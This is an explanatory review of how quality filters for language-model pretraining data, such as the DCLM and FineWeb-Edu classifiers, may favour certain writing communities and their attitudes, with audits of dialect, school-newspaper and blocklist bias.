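# Quality filters for language-model training data and the attitudes of the communities they favour

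## What quality filters are and why attitude might matter

A quality filter is a rule or classifier that decides which documents a developer keeps when preparing text to train a large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into categories. Filters discard most of the web text that developers collect. Many score a page by how closely it resembles writing the developer trusts, such as Wikipedia articles, news, books and popular forum answers. People who write such texts also express attitudes towards their readers and the people they discuss. A filter meant to select good information may therefore also select those attitudes, and a model may then learn them. Whether this happens is an open question, and most of the evidence addresses only part of it.

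Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the first and longer stage, the model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a very large corpus from the tokens before it. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes this stage and the web text used for it. A pretrained model can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training teaches it to behave like one, using example answers, judgments about which of several answers is better, and rewards for success at a task. Pretraining corpora can run to trillions of words, too many for people to read. According to *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026), this scale pushes developers towards coarse selection methods that need little computation, while the smaller collections used in post-training allow fine-grained choices.

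Much of the pretraining text comes from the web pool, the large body of crawled pages from which a filter selects. The usual source is Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that has been running since 2007. Penedo and colleagues mention that it contains boilerplate (menus, cookie notices and the like), gibberish and enormous numbers of duplicates, and they found that even basic cleaning produced better models. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text to 570 gigabytes for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

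The company Reflection, in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), started with 100.8 trillion tokens of English web text, excluding pages on mathematics, code and science. Removing near-duplicates left 47.0 trillion. Simple rules about measurable features of a page cut that to 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier cut it to 6.7 trillion. The classifier removed more than half of the text that reached it, but only about 8% of the original volume. Most of the text was lost in the earlier steps. These were not entirely neutral, even though they look like routine cleaning, because Reflection's team chose its rules partly by how much each one raised the average score that another language model gave to the surviving pages.

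### How the meaning of "quality" changed

Early developers hardly needed filters. BERT, a 2018 model, was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. In the Stanford lecture *Data, Data, and Data*, Held points out that BERT's developers assumed both sources were good.

In 2019, OpenAI used Reddit votes to select web pages for GPT-2's training data. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues report that they found much of Common Crawl unintelligible. They instead collected the pages behind links that had earned at least three karma, Reddit's tally of upvotes, which they took as a sign that other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". This gave them slightly over 8 million documents. The dataset held the linked pages, not the Reddit discussions around them, so it reflected what Reddit users liked to read rather than how they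 wrote. Held notes that the method favours genres popular on the site, such as news.

For GPT-3, OpenAI selected web pages by their similarity to a reference set instead of by Reddit votes. A reference set is the group of texts that a developer gives a classifier as examples of high quality. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) explains that OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish raw Common Crawl from a reference set containing the Reddit-linked pages, Wikipedia and books. A page that no Reddit user had ever seen could now pass if its words were similar enough. Other teams used different reference sets. *AboutMe* (2024) lists the Pile, an open dataset whose makers used Reddit-linked pages as their standard, and LLaMA and RedPajama, whose standard was pages that Wikipedia cites.

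Penedo and colleagues released FineWeb-Edu in 2024, using a description of the desired text instead of a reference set. A language model rated sample pages for educational value, and a smaller classifier was trained to imitate the ratings. Filtering reduced the dataset from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Resemblance still has some effect on the scores. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) found that rewriting a page in the style of Wikipedia tends to raise its score.

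The same year, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) returned to reference sets in *DataComp-LM* (DCLM) and compared several. The best set combined OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and high-scoring posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Models trained on the 10% of documents most like this set averaged 41.0 on a group of 22 language tasks, where zero means guessing. A mixture resembling GPT-3's reference set gave 37.5, and Wikipedia alone gave 35.7. Li and colleagues also found that human judgments of quality were of limited value for picking good training data. They chose the reference set by benchmark scores, which do not measure whether a text is kind or scornful.

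"Quality" still has roughly that meaning. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) defines it as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pretraining, and adds that this is not the document's intrinsic quality. Nobody in this history set out to select for an attitude, so if filters do, it is a by-product.

### Filters in use in 2026

Held sorts filters into three types: rules, classifiers, and perplexity filters, which drop text that is too improbable under a small model trained on trusted writing. Developers often combine them, using rules to screen for things such as length, repetition and blocked websites, and then a classifier to rank the remaining pages. Ostendorff calls fastText, a fast and simple word-based classifier, the prevailing choice, usually with high-quality English text as its reference set.

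Recent models vary somewhat from this pattern. *Olmo 3* (2025) sorts pages into 24 topics and then into 20 quality tiers within each topic, so pages on politics compete only with each other. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes selection that begins with educational value and adds difficulty in later stages. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a series of classifiers, starting with those that need the least compute. A check on useful factual documents found that 24% had been in its raw corpus but were removed during selection. Filter scores can also affect how often a model sees a page. Reflection trained Beam on the highest-scoring English pages up to about twice, which gives the classifier's preferences extra weight. *DataOrchestra* (2026) observes that developers now commonly use language models to clean or write training text. This adds a source of tone other than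 web communities.

These filters differ in which pages they rate as good. Reflection tested the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers on a small set of pages its staff had labelled good or bad. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.65 and 0.52 respectively. The set was deliberately difficult (it included well-written pages on taboo subjects) and reflected one company's judgment, but the scores on ordinary web pages were only 0.60 and 0.66. An attitude found in the output of one filter may therefore not be one that the others select for.

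Filtering may not always be useful, either. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) report experiments in which large enough models, trained for long enough, did best on unfiltered text. They estimate that the same could hold for DCLM's whole pool of 240 trillion tokens at about 10^30 arithmetic operations. By the usual rule of thumb, that is about 300,000 times the computation used to pretrain Beam, so filters remain worth studying for now.

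### Register, dialect and attitude

Three properties of a text are easy to run together. Register is a variety of language tied to a situation of use, such as a news report, a set of instructions or a forum discussion. Dialect is a variety tied to a group of speakers; African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English used by many African Americans, is an example. Attitude is the stance a text takes towards its readers or the people it discusses, apart from its subject matter. Here is one fact in three tones:

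- Neutral: "Water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, so pasta takes longer to cook there."
- Condescending: "As you would know if you had paid attention at school, water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains. Do try giving the pasta a little longer."
- Ironic at outsiders' expense: "Another visitor from the lowlands has discovered that our mountains are broken. Water boils at a lower temperature up here, so pasta takes longer. We break the news to them every summer."

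All three versions give the same fact in the same dialect, and all three could appear as answers in a cooking forum, so the register need not differ either. The difference is in how people are treated. Condescension is language that treats the reader, or the person under discussion, as less able or less important than the writer. The last version shows in-group contempt, which is scorn for outsiders that members of a community use to signal that they belong. Its joke only works for readers who consider themselves locals.

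Some pipelines screen for hostile language. Penedo and colleagues describe C4, an older dataset whose makers dropped every page with a word from a "bad words" list, and Dolma, which adds a classifier for toxic text. A word list would let all three answers through, because none contains an obscenity. The answers are also about equally useful to a reader who wants only the cooking advice, so there is no obvious reason why a filter that ranks pages by useful content would rank the polite one higher.

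### From the filter to the finished model

The favoured communities are encyclopedia editors, journalists, published authors and regular contributors to technical forums. "High-status" describes the standing of their text, not their income; many Wikipedia editors are unpaid. Editors, publishers or voters have usually approved such writing before any filter runs, and developers use it as a standard for judging other text. Li and colleagues name Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, among the sources that developers often add directly to filtered web text because they consider them high-quality.

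Scoring pages may amount to choosing among communities. Ostendorff ran ten classifiers over about 3 million pages from some 530,000 websites and found that differences between sites accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in scores. But websites differ in subject and language as well as in who writes for them, and these figures do not separate the effects of each.

The claim that filters pass an attitude on to models needs four things to be true:

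1. The filter favours text from certain communities.
2. Text from those communities carries the attitude more often than the rest of the web pool does.
3. A model trained on the filtered text acquires the attitude.
4. Post-training leaves the attitude in place.

A filter that favours an often condescending community may not select condescending text, because it might keep the community's neutral pages and drop its quarrels. This can be checked directly by measuring enrichment, which is a feature's share of the filtered text divided by its share of the web pool. If 2% of pages in the pool are condescending and 3% of the kept pages are, enrichment is 1.5 and the filter has concentrated condescension. If only 1% of the kept pages are, enrichment is 0.5 and the filter has reduced condescension. Likewise, a model trained on condescending text may not be condescending to users, although it has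 to represent condescension in some form to predict that text well.

Researchers have audited filters for dialect, social class, topic and register. No published study appears to have traced an attitude from the filter to a finished assistant, so the argument that filters affect an assistant's attitudes has to rely on separate evidence for each step.

There are three competing views on how that evidence will turn out. The first is that filters favour the language of privileged writers and so carry a language ideology, an often unspoken belief about which ways of using language are correct or valuable. The second is that filters mainly remove noise and choose subject matter, with little further effect on attitude. The third is that post-training decides a model's manner whatever the filter did. *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) states the idea behind the third view: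 "Fine-tuning teaches format and style while knowledge comes from pretraining." Fine-tuning here means further training on a smaller set of examples. The sentence summarises earlier work rather than reporting a result of the paper, whose experiments concern retrieving facts, not tone.

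## How a writer's tone can enter a quality score

Developers mainly select pages by their similarity to a reference set, by a language model's ratings, or by readers' votes. A writer's tone can affect each method's results differently, even though nobody is selecting for tone.

### Building a classifier from a reference set

DCLM's classifier is a useful case because Li and colleagues published the recipe and other developers still use the result. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, describe it as a widely used scorer for Common Crawl. The recipe has six steps:

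1. Choose a reference set. Li's team used 200,000 examples, half from OpenHermes 2.5 (the collection of instructions with answers) and half from r/ExplainLikeImFive, or ELI5, the Reddit forum for simple explanations.
2. Sample the web pool. The team drew 200,000 random documents from web text after an initial cleaning.
3. Turn each document into features. fastText records the words and the pairs of adjacent words, and ignores word order beyond that. Adding the pairs raised the average benchmark score from 40.0 to 41.0.
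4. Fit the classifier. In effect, the program gives each word and pair a weight, and adjusts the weights until they separate the reference examples from the random documents as well as possible.
5. Score every document in the pool. The score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the document belongs with the reference set.
6. Keep the top 10%. Looser cut-offs of 15% and 20% gave lower benchmark averages, 39.8 and 38.7.

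To choose ELI5 examples, the team paired each post with the answer that had the most karma, taking the longest if answers tied. They kept a pair only if the post had a score of at least 0, the best comment had a score of at least 5, and there were at least 3 comments in total. None of these criteria concerned how the answer treated the person who asked.

Li and colleagues knew that a classifier will use any cue that works. When they tried Wikipedia as a reference set, they first deleted the headings "See Also" and "References", because at least one of them occurs in 90% of articles and the classifier might have relied on them instead of the content. They also suspected that leftover menus and notices in the random web documents could mislead it. A community's stock phrases can also act as cues, but the recipe has no step for removing them.

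### What the score rewards

The score of an ideal classifier follows from Bayes' theorem. Let p_ref(x) be the probability of drawing document x from the reference set, and p_pool(x) the probability of drawing it from the web pool. Mix equal numbers of documents from both and pick one. The probability that it came from the reference set is:

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_pool(x))

Dividing the top and bottom by p_pool(x) shows that the score depends only on the ratio p_ref(x) / p_pool(x). So a document can rank highly without being typical of the reference set, provided it is much rarer in the pool than in the reference set, as Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) point out in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*.

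The same reasoning applies to the parts of a document. If features occur independently of one another, the ratio for the whole document is the product of the ratios for its features. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so each feature that is present adds this amount to the document's log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)):

ln(share of reference texts with the feature / share of pool texts with the feature)

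Whether or not the developer values a feature, it raises the score if it is more common in the reference set than in the pool, and adds nothing if it is equally common in both. A feature's absence also affects the score, though only slightly if the feature is rare.

DCLM's classifier shows an unplanned preference in how it handles computer code. Ma and colleagues found that it kept too little code-related text from Common Crawl, and that models trained on its selection did worse on code than models trained on pages chosen for variety. They attribute this to the narrow reference set. The preference concerns subject rather than tone, but the classifier's formula does not distinguish between the two.

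As an invented example of tone, suppose the phrase "as anyone can see" appears in 6% of the reference texts and 2% of the pool. (A reference set like DCLM's could reach 6% if 10% of its ELI5 examples and 2% of its OpenHermes examples contained the phrase.) The ratio is 3, so the phrase adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the log-odds. This would raise a page's score from 0.5 to 0.75, or from 0.1 to 0.25.

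With the two percentages swapped, the phrase would subtract 1.1 and the filter would work against condescension. The direction of the effect depends on whether the trusted writers are more condescending than the rest of the web, which is also harsh in places. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that a significant number of toxic documents remain in FineWeb even after cleaning.

The assumption of independence also fails in real text. If condescending phrases mostly occur in long explanations, the fitting process may assign much of the weight to other words typical of explanations. Because fastText averages over all the words in a document, a single phrase also affects the score less in a long one.

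### From a higher score to a larger share

A higher score matters only if it lifts a document over the cut-off. In another invented example, 200 of the 10,000 documents in a pool, or 2%, are condescending. A filter keeps 1,000 documents (10% of the pool), including 40 condescending ones (20% of the 200). The condescending share therefore rises from 2% to 4%, an enrichment of 2.

Enrichment is the share of condescending documents the filter keeps divided by the share of all documents it keeps, which here is 20% divided by 10%, or 2.

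An enrichment of 2 does not establish that the classifier responds to condescension. Suppose that it responds only to length. It keeps 30% of long documents and 5% of short ones, whatever their tone, and condescending documents happen to be longer than most:

| | In the pool | Condescending | Kept | Condescending and kept | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long documents | 2,000 | 120 (6%) | 600 | 36 (6%) | 1 |
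| Short documents | 8,000 | 80 (1%) | 400 | 4 (1%) | 1 |
| All documents | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 2 |

The totals are the same as before, but the effect disappears when long and short documents are examined separately. Differences in subject, register or website could produce the same pattern. The filter still raises the condescending share of the training text to 4%, but the remedy depends on the cause. In this case, a politer reference set would not help if the classifier still preferred long documents, whereas keeping 10% of the long documents and 10% of the short ones would return the share to 2%.

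### Ratings from a language model

FineWeb-Edu uses a model's ratings instead of a reference set. Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, rate 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. They then turned each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. They fitted a simple formula to 410,000 of the rated pages to predict the rating from the embedding, and tested it on the rest. The formula needs little enough computing power to run on the whole of FineWeb, and the team kept every page there with a rounded score of 3 or more.

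Here a feature raises a page's score if the rating model tends to give higher marks to pages that have it. How common the feature is in the pool no longer matters in itself. The marks depend on the wording of the prompt and, where the prompt gives no instruction, on the rating model's own tendencies.

The FineWeb-Edu prompt gives almost no guidance on tone. It awards up to five points, one for each criterion, and no criterion mentions respect, sarcasm or the writer's view of the reader. Its remarks on style are about clarity. A page can earn the second point despite an incoherent style, but it needs coherence for the third, a "clear and consistent writing style" for the fourth, and a style that is easy to follow for the fifth.

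Some expectations about tone are implicit in the prompt. A page suited to teaching young children presumably contains no open insults. The prompt also likens good pages to textbook chapters and tutorials, in which someone who knows a subject addresses someone who does not. Penedo's team aimed the prompt at school level to keep the rating model from favouring highly technical pages such as research abstracts, not to set a tone, but an adult may still find a schoolteacher's voice patronising.

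*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) includes a prompt for judging answers from AI systems, and it covers tone with labels that range from supportive to dismissive. The label for patronising answers covers "excessive simplification or unnecessary didactic tone", and one of its examples is "Let me explain this in the simplest possible way." The FineWeb-Edu prompt does not cover tone, so a rater using it would have no reason to mark that sentence down and might even count it towards ease of reading.

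Researchers have also used the FineWeb-Edu wording for other languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) uses the original prompt and adds only information about the language.

In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) wanted broader material for their French and English models, so they selected for linguistic quality and meaningfulness instead of educational value. They had a later Llama model label 500,000 pages as low, medium or high quality, then trained a small classifier to copy the labels. The criteria were accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar and language, depth, and usefulness. The closest they come to tone is a phrase under grammar about the "appropriateness of language for the intended audience". A rater could use that phrase to mark down a rude reply to a beginner, but could equally use it to approve a post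 in which experts mock beginners to amuse other experts, since the mockery suits its intended audience.

Li and colleagues tested a rating prompt that included a question about whether the text was free from harmful content. This question is a little closer to judging manners, although few people would call ordinary condescension harmful. In a comparison of small models, this filter had an average benchmark score of 28.6, against 30.2 for fastText. The team did not pursue it, partly because of the cost of running it on a large corpus.

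The rewriting test by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz shows how much presentation can affect such scores. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles and told it to preserve the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the effect was larger for two classifiers from the chip company Nvidia. FineWeb-Edu rejected the original but accepted the rewrite for 6% or 7% of the documents (the paper gives both figures). Scores rose in all 26 subject categories.

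The pair traced part of the problem to the rating model. They asked students to rate 100 of the pages whose scores had changed most, using the same criteria as the model. The students' scores were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's.

Wikipedia's house style is neutral, so if these results bear on attitude at all, they suggest that FineWeb-Edu scores impersonal writing higher than scornful writing. But the rewriting changed structure, vocabulary and tone together. A fairer test would compare the scores of a polite and a condescending version of the same page, with everything else unchanged.

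Some developers combine ratings with a reference set. *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM dataset filtered with DCLM's classifier and one of IBM's own. IBM trained its classifier on 200,000 positive examples. Of these, 190,000 were textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles written by a language model called Mixtral, and 10,000 were web pages that a larger Mixtral model had rated highly for educational value. The negative examples were pages with low ratings. Because a single language model wrote 95% of the positive examples, phrases that are more common in Mixtral's writing than in the low-rated pages will tend to raise a page's score.

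### Votes

Reddit votes selected the linked pages in GPT-2's training data and the ELI5 half of DCLM's reference set. A vote records that a reader approved of something but not why. People may upvote an answer because they saw it first, or because it is correct, clear, or funny at the asker's expense.

Taking only the top answer can magnify a small preference. In another invented example, every thread has ten answers, one of which is sarcastic. If voters ignore tone, the sarcastic answer comes top in 10% of threads. If it is three times as likely to win as any other answer, it comes top in 25%. If it is only a third as likely to win, it comes top in less than 4%. The real figure depends on how forum users behave. The classifier then applies their preferences, whatever they are, to pages that none of them has read.

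DCLM's selection rule complicates the link between votes and tone. A best comment needs a score of only 5, so in a quiet thread a few readers can decide which answer becomes an example of high quality. The classifier also learned from each post and its answer together, so the asker's words influence it as well as the answerer's.

Despite its name, the forum is meant for laypeople, not five-year-olds. But people go there for simplified explanations, so a degree of simplification that would be patronising elsewhere may be what the asker requested. A classifier that reduces the text to weights for words doesn't record that request, so the same phrases can raise the score of a page whose readers never asked for simplification.

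### What word counts can detect of irony

Condescension often shows in wording such as "obviously" or "as you would know", which a word-based classifier can detect. Irony is harder to detect because the writer means something other than what the words usually mean. In the ironic cooking answer, a visitor "has discovered that our mountains are broken". Taken separately, "visitor", "discovered" and "mountains" could come from a tourist brochure, and "are broken" from a repair manual. To get the joke, a reader has to know that nothing is wrong with the mountains and that the writer lives there.

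*Bias Beneath the Tone* (2025), a study of tone in assistant-style replies, lists sarcasm, hedging and contrastive framing among the things that word-count models may miss. This is an expectation, offered as part of the case for trying a more complex model, and not a measured failure rate.

A filter can select ironic text without detecting irony. Some irony has conventional markers, such as the "/s" that Reddit users often put at the end of a sarcastic comment, or stock phrases like "oh, great" and "thanks, genius". If these markers are more common in the reference set than in the pool, pages that contain them score higher. Irony can also be more common in some subjects than in others. If people who explain physics joke more than people who sell shoes, a filter that scores physics pages above shoe-shop pages will raise the share of jokes, even if none of its highly weighted words is a joking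 one. The list of weights is therefore a poor guide to whether a filter favours irony, and someone has to examine the pages it keeps and the pages it drops.

Embeddings can represent words in context, so a classifier that uses them could respond to some irony that word counts miss. But it may score only the beginning of a long page. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz report that the embedding model behind FineWeb-Edu's classifier takes at most 512 tokens, roughly 400 English words, and Godey and colleagues cut pages to the same length before scoring them. A sneer in the last paragraph of a long article therefore has no effect on either score, whereas fastText counts every word on the page.

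## The view that filters favour the language of privileged writers

One group of critics starts from the fact that people from some social groups wrote far more of the trusted texts than others did. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, argued that a filter modelled on such texts ranks the language of privileged writers above other people's, and tested the claim on a reconstruction of GPT-3's filter. The view persists in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research in the field, which says that quality filters often exclude whole communities and topics.

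### Why no corpus is neutral

Gururangan and colleagues argue that anyone who filters has to decide which text deserves to stay, and that this value judgment always rests on a language ideology, though developers tend to present filtering as routine cleaning. A familiar example of such an ideology is the belief that one variety of a language is naturally more correct, clear or objective than the others. People who believe this may mark down a second-language speaker and think they are only upholding a standard.

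On this argument, a developer cannot escape the problem by finding a better corpus. Nobody can collect a random sample of everything people write, so every corpus leaves some language out, and the reasons for choosing one corpus over another depend on what the developer thinks language is for. A corpus that suits a program for answering factual questions may not suit a program that has to understand teenagers' messages. Gururangan's team concludes that "there is no truly general-purpose corpus". They accept that some selection is inevitable, but want developers to give their reasons for it and examine what they throw away.

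*The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (2024) supports this view with an argument from linguistics. Its central claim is that a language model always models the variety of language its training corpus represents, whether or not the developer had one in mind. A filter that changes the mix of varieties in the corpus therefore changes which variety the model represents.

To identify which ideology is involved, Gururangan and colleagues turn to research on who writes the usual reference texts. Most Wikipedia editors are men, rural people are less likely to edit, and a small number of editors produce most of the content. In 2018, racial minorities made up 37% of the US population but 17% of newsroom staff and 13% of newsroom leaders. The team also examined OpenWebText, an open copy of the Reddit-linked pages that OpenAI collected for GPT-2. Of its 311,000 web domains, 1% supplied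 75% of the documents, and the most common were large British and American news outlets. A classifier that learns to recognise text like this should give lower scores to text written differently, and the people who write it will more often be rural, poorer or less formally educated.

### The school newspaper audit

The prediction is hard to test because web pages rarely reveal much about who wrote them. Gururangan's team therefore used online newspapers from US high schools. The articles are all in one broad genre, and each school's postal code links it to census data about the area. After cleaning, the collection held 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools, published between 2010 and 2019.

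The team rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description. They trained a classifier to separate 240 million words of reference text (equal parts Wikipedia, OpenWebText and a large collection of e-books) from 240 million words of Common Crawl. It classified about 92% of unseen text correctly. The classifier gives each article a score between 0 and 1. A report on Nike's advertising campaign with the American footballer Colin Kaepernick scored 0.99, while an interview with a pupil about to graduate scored 0.001.

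Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas had higher average scores. Because these advantages tend to occur together, the team ran a regression on 968 schools to estimate how much the score changes with each feature when the others stay the same.

Its coefficient for the rural share of a county's population was −0.069. The share runs from 0 to 1, so a school in an entirely rural county would score on average 6.9 percentage points lower on the filter's scale than a similar school in an entirely urban one. If two counties' rural shares differ by 10 percentage points, the expected gap in scores is about 0.7 points. The coefficients for home values and school size give the change in score for each doubling.

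The table converts the main coefficients into percentage points of average score. It also includes two regressions from the paper's appendix, one that adds the racial make-up of each school and one that adds the county's Republican vote share in 2016. An asterisk marks estimates statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Difference between schools | Main regression | With racial make-up added | With Republican vote added |
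|---|---|---|---|
| County 10 points more rural | −0.7* | −0.7* | −0.2 |
| 10 points more adults with a degree | +0.6* | +0.5* | +0.7* |
| Home values twice as high | +1.0* | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Twice as many pupils | +0.6* | +0.5* | +0.6* |
| Public instead of private | +1.5* | +2.0* | +1.7* |

Each effect is small, but they add up. The main regression predicts a gap of nearly 10 points between the average scores of two example schools. One has 500 pupils and is in a county that is 60% rural, where 20% of local adults have degrees and a typical home costs $150,000. The other has 2,000 pupils and is in a fully urban county, where 60% of local adults have degrees and a typical home costs $600,000.

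The regression's features accounted for 14% of the variation in school averages (R² = 0.14), and factors the team did not include accounted for the rest. A school's location and resources are therefore a poor guide to how its newspaper will score, although the low R² does not make the coefficients wrong.

The evidence about wealth is the weakest. The effect of home values was no longer distinguishable from zero in either additional regression, while the effects of education and school size remained in both. Public schools scored higher than private ones, which doesn't fit a simple account based on privilege. The shares of Black and Hispanic pupils had no detectable effect. Republican vote share had a clear effect, and including it removed the rural effect. Scores were about 1.1 points lower for every extra 10 points of Republican vote. Gururangan and colleagues think wealth and geography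 are more plausible causes of differences in pupils' writing than parents' politics. That is reasonable, but the features overlap too much for these data to settle the question.

The school regression also did not control for the articles' subjects. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, subject made a much larger difference than any factor in the table. A piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and a piece about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, while using a first- or second-person pronoun ("I", "we", "you") subtracted 5. If newspapers at large city schools carry more national politics and fewer notices about school events, some of the gap between schools is due to subject matter. *AboutMe* similarly attributes differences in how filters treat writers' occupations to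 the topics the filters favour.

Supporters of this view can reply that people's circumstances shape what they write about, so a filter that favours certain subjects still excludes certain people. This is a fair reply about who gets into the corpus, but it is less helpful in explaining which attitudes do, because a filter that favours election coverage could admit any tone in which people cover elections.

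### Could the filter simply be choosing better writing?

Larger schools in educated areas might produce better newspapers, in which case the filter's higher scores for them would reflect merit. Gururangan's team compared the filter's scores with three other standards of quality.

The filter's scores did not differ significantly between about 9,900 articles from news sources that a rating site considers factually reliable and 7,700 from unreliable ones. One article claiming that the German government was starting to starve unvaccinated people to death scored 0.93.

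The second test used 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The correlation between the examiners' marks and the filter's scores was only 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The filter's scores varied far more with the exam question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while essays on whether it is best to travel in a guided group averaged 0.05. The travel question tends to prompt writing about personal experience, which fits the lower scores linked to "I" and "you" in the opinion pieces.

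Finally, the team scored books that had won Pulitzer Prizes. The poetry and plays scored lower than the fiction and non-fiction, and also lower than fan fiction.

These results make it hard to defend this filter as a judge of accuracy, language skill or literary merit. They also complicate the view that it favours privileged writers. As the team points out, literary awards reflect an ideology of their own, and 84% of Pulitzer Prizes between 1918 and 2016 went to white authors. Yet the filter gave low scores to work by prize-winning poets and playwrights, who have about as much literary standing as a writer can get. It favours certain kinds of text, and high-status people write some of the kinds it scores low.

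### Dialect and the C4 blocklist

The school newspaper study did not measure dialect; the evidence on dialect comes from other audits. Later authors sometimes cite the study as if it had measured dialect. For example, *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) credits it with finding that filters disproportionately label non-standard varieties as low quality, and links this to models' weaker performance in those varieties.

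An early study, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version of the dataset made without the "bad words" list that C4's makers used to drop pages. The list was a blocklist, not a quality classifier, and its compilers originally made it to keep certain words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. To estimate dialect, the researchers used a detector that other linguists had trained on tweets with known locations and on census data about race. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents that the detector labelled African American English and 32% of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it labelled White-aligned English. Only 31% of a sample of removed documents fell into largely sexual groups, and the rest included pages on medicine, law and politics.

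Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested the same list alongside three other filters for harmful content. Among sentences that at least one of the four flagged, the list flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they read, though the researchers chose many of these because the automated systems disagreed on them. The study concerns the people a text mentions, who may not be the people who wrote it.

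### African American Language in newer corpora

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, applied the tweet-trained detector to 12 open corpora and then tested newer filters. They compared African American Language (AAL) with White Mainstream English, their term for the variety associated with white Americans and common in places such as Wikipedia. The detector labelled very few documents AAL in any corpus:

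| Corpus | Share labelled AAL | Documents per million |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% | 1,800 |
| Dolma | 0.12% | 1,200 |
| C4 | 0.07% | 700 |
| FineWeb | 0.03% | 300 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% | 100 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% | 9 |

RedPajama-v2 is relatively lightly filtered, while FineWeb-Edu is heavily filtered. Since FineWeb-Edu is a selection from FineWeb, the rough enrichment for AAL-labelled documents is 0.0009 divided by 0.03, or 0.03, which means their share of the corpus fell by a factor of about 30. The team could only sample some of the corpora because they were so large, and the RedPajama-v2 estimate is especially uncertain (0.09% to 0.27%), but sampling error could not explain a gap this large.

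Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on about 235,000 RedPajama-v2 documents that the detector confidently labelled AAL and an equal number that it confidently labelled White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 gave the AAL set lower scores on average. These were a language detector, a toxicity classifier and 11 of the 14 quality filters.

Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that used Wikipedia as their reference set. This is surprising, since Wikipedia is a standard example of White Mainstream English. A filter evidently need not favour the dialect of its reference set.

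The main weakness is the detector used to identify African American Language (AAL). Deas and colleagues asked three native AAL speakers with training in linguistics to judge 1,054 texts from C4 that the detector had labelled AAL. The annotators found AAL features in 44.7% of the texts that the detector gave a 50% to 60% probability of being AAL, but in only 23.0% of those it gave a probability of at least 90%. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or the names of rappers.

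This affects the filter comparison more than the overall shares, because the comparison used only texts with a probability of at least 80%. In C4, fewer than a third of such texts had AAL features that a native speaker could identify. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, the 13 filters may mostly have been giving low scores to keyword lists, which almost any definition of quality would exclude. Length may also have affected the result, because the White Mainstream English texts were about 50% longer on average. The same doubt applies to the thirtyfold drop between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, and to some extent to the older blocklist result, which relied on the same detector.

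A second experiment used transcripts of conversations with AAL speakers. Eleven of the 16 filters scored these transcripts higher than AAL tweets or hip-hop lyrics, so genre matters here as well. But the experiment had no matching conversations in White Mainstream English, so it can't show whether filters penalise AAL within the same genre. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, because natural AAL speech rarely appears online in written form.

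The audits give good evidence that the C4 blocklist removed text unevenly, fair evidence that GPT-3's filter gave somewhat higher scores to pupils in educated and urban areas, and weaker evidence that newer quality filters penalise AAL itself. The pattern does not extend to every disadvantaged group. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, rebuilt two filters of the GPT-3 type and counted the named people in the sentences they removed. The version with Wikipedia as its reference set removed 15.1% of mentions of Western men and 12.7% of mentions of Western women. With OpenWebText, the figures were 44.6% and 33.1%. Men also lost more mentions than women among people with origins in formerly colonised countries. Wikipedia has far more text about men than about women, so a filter that reproduced this imbalance should have removed a larger share of the mentions of women.

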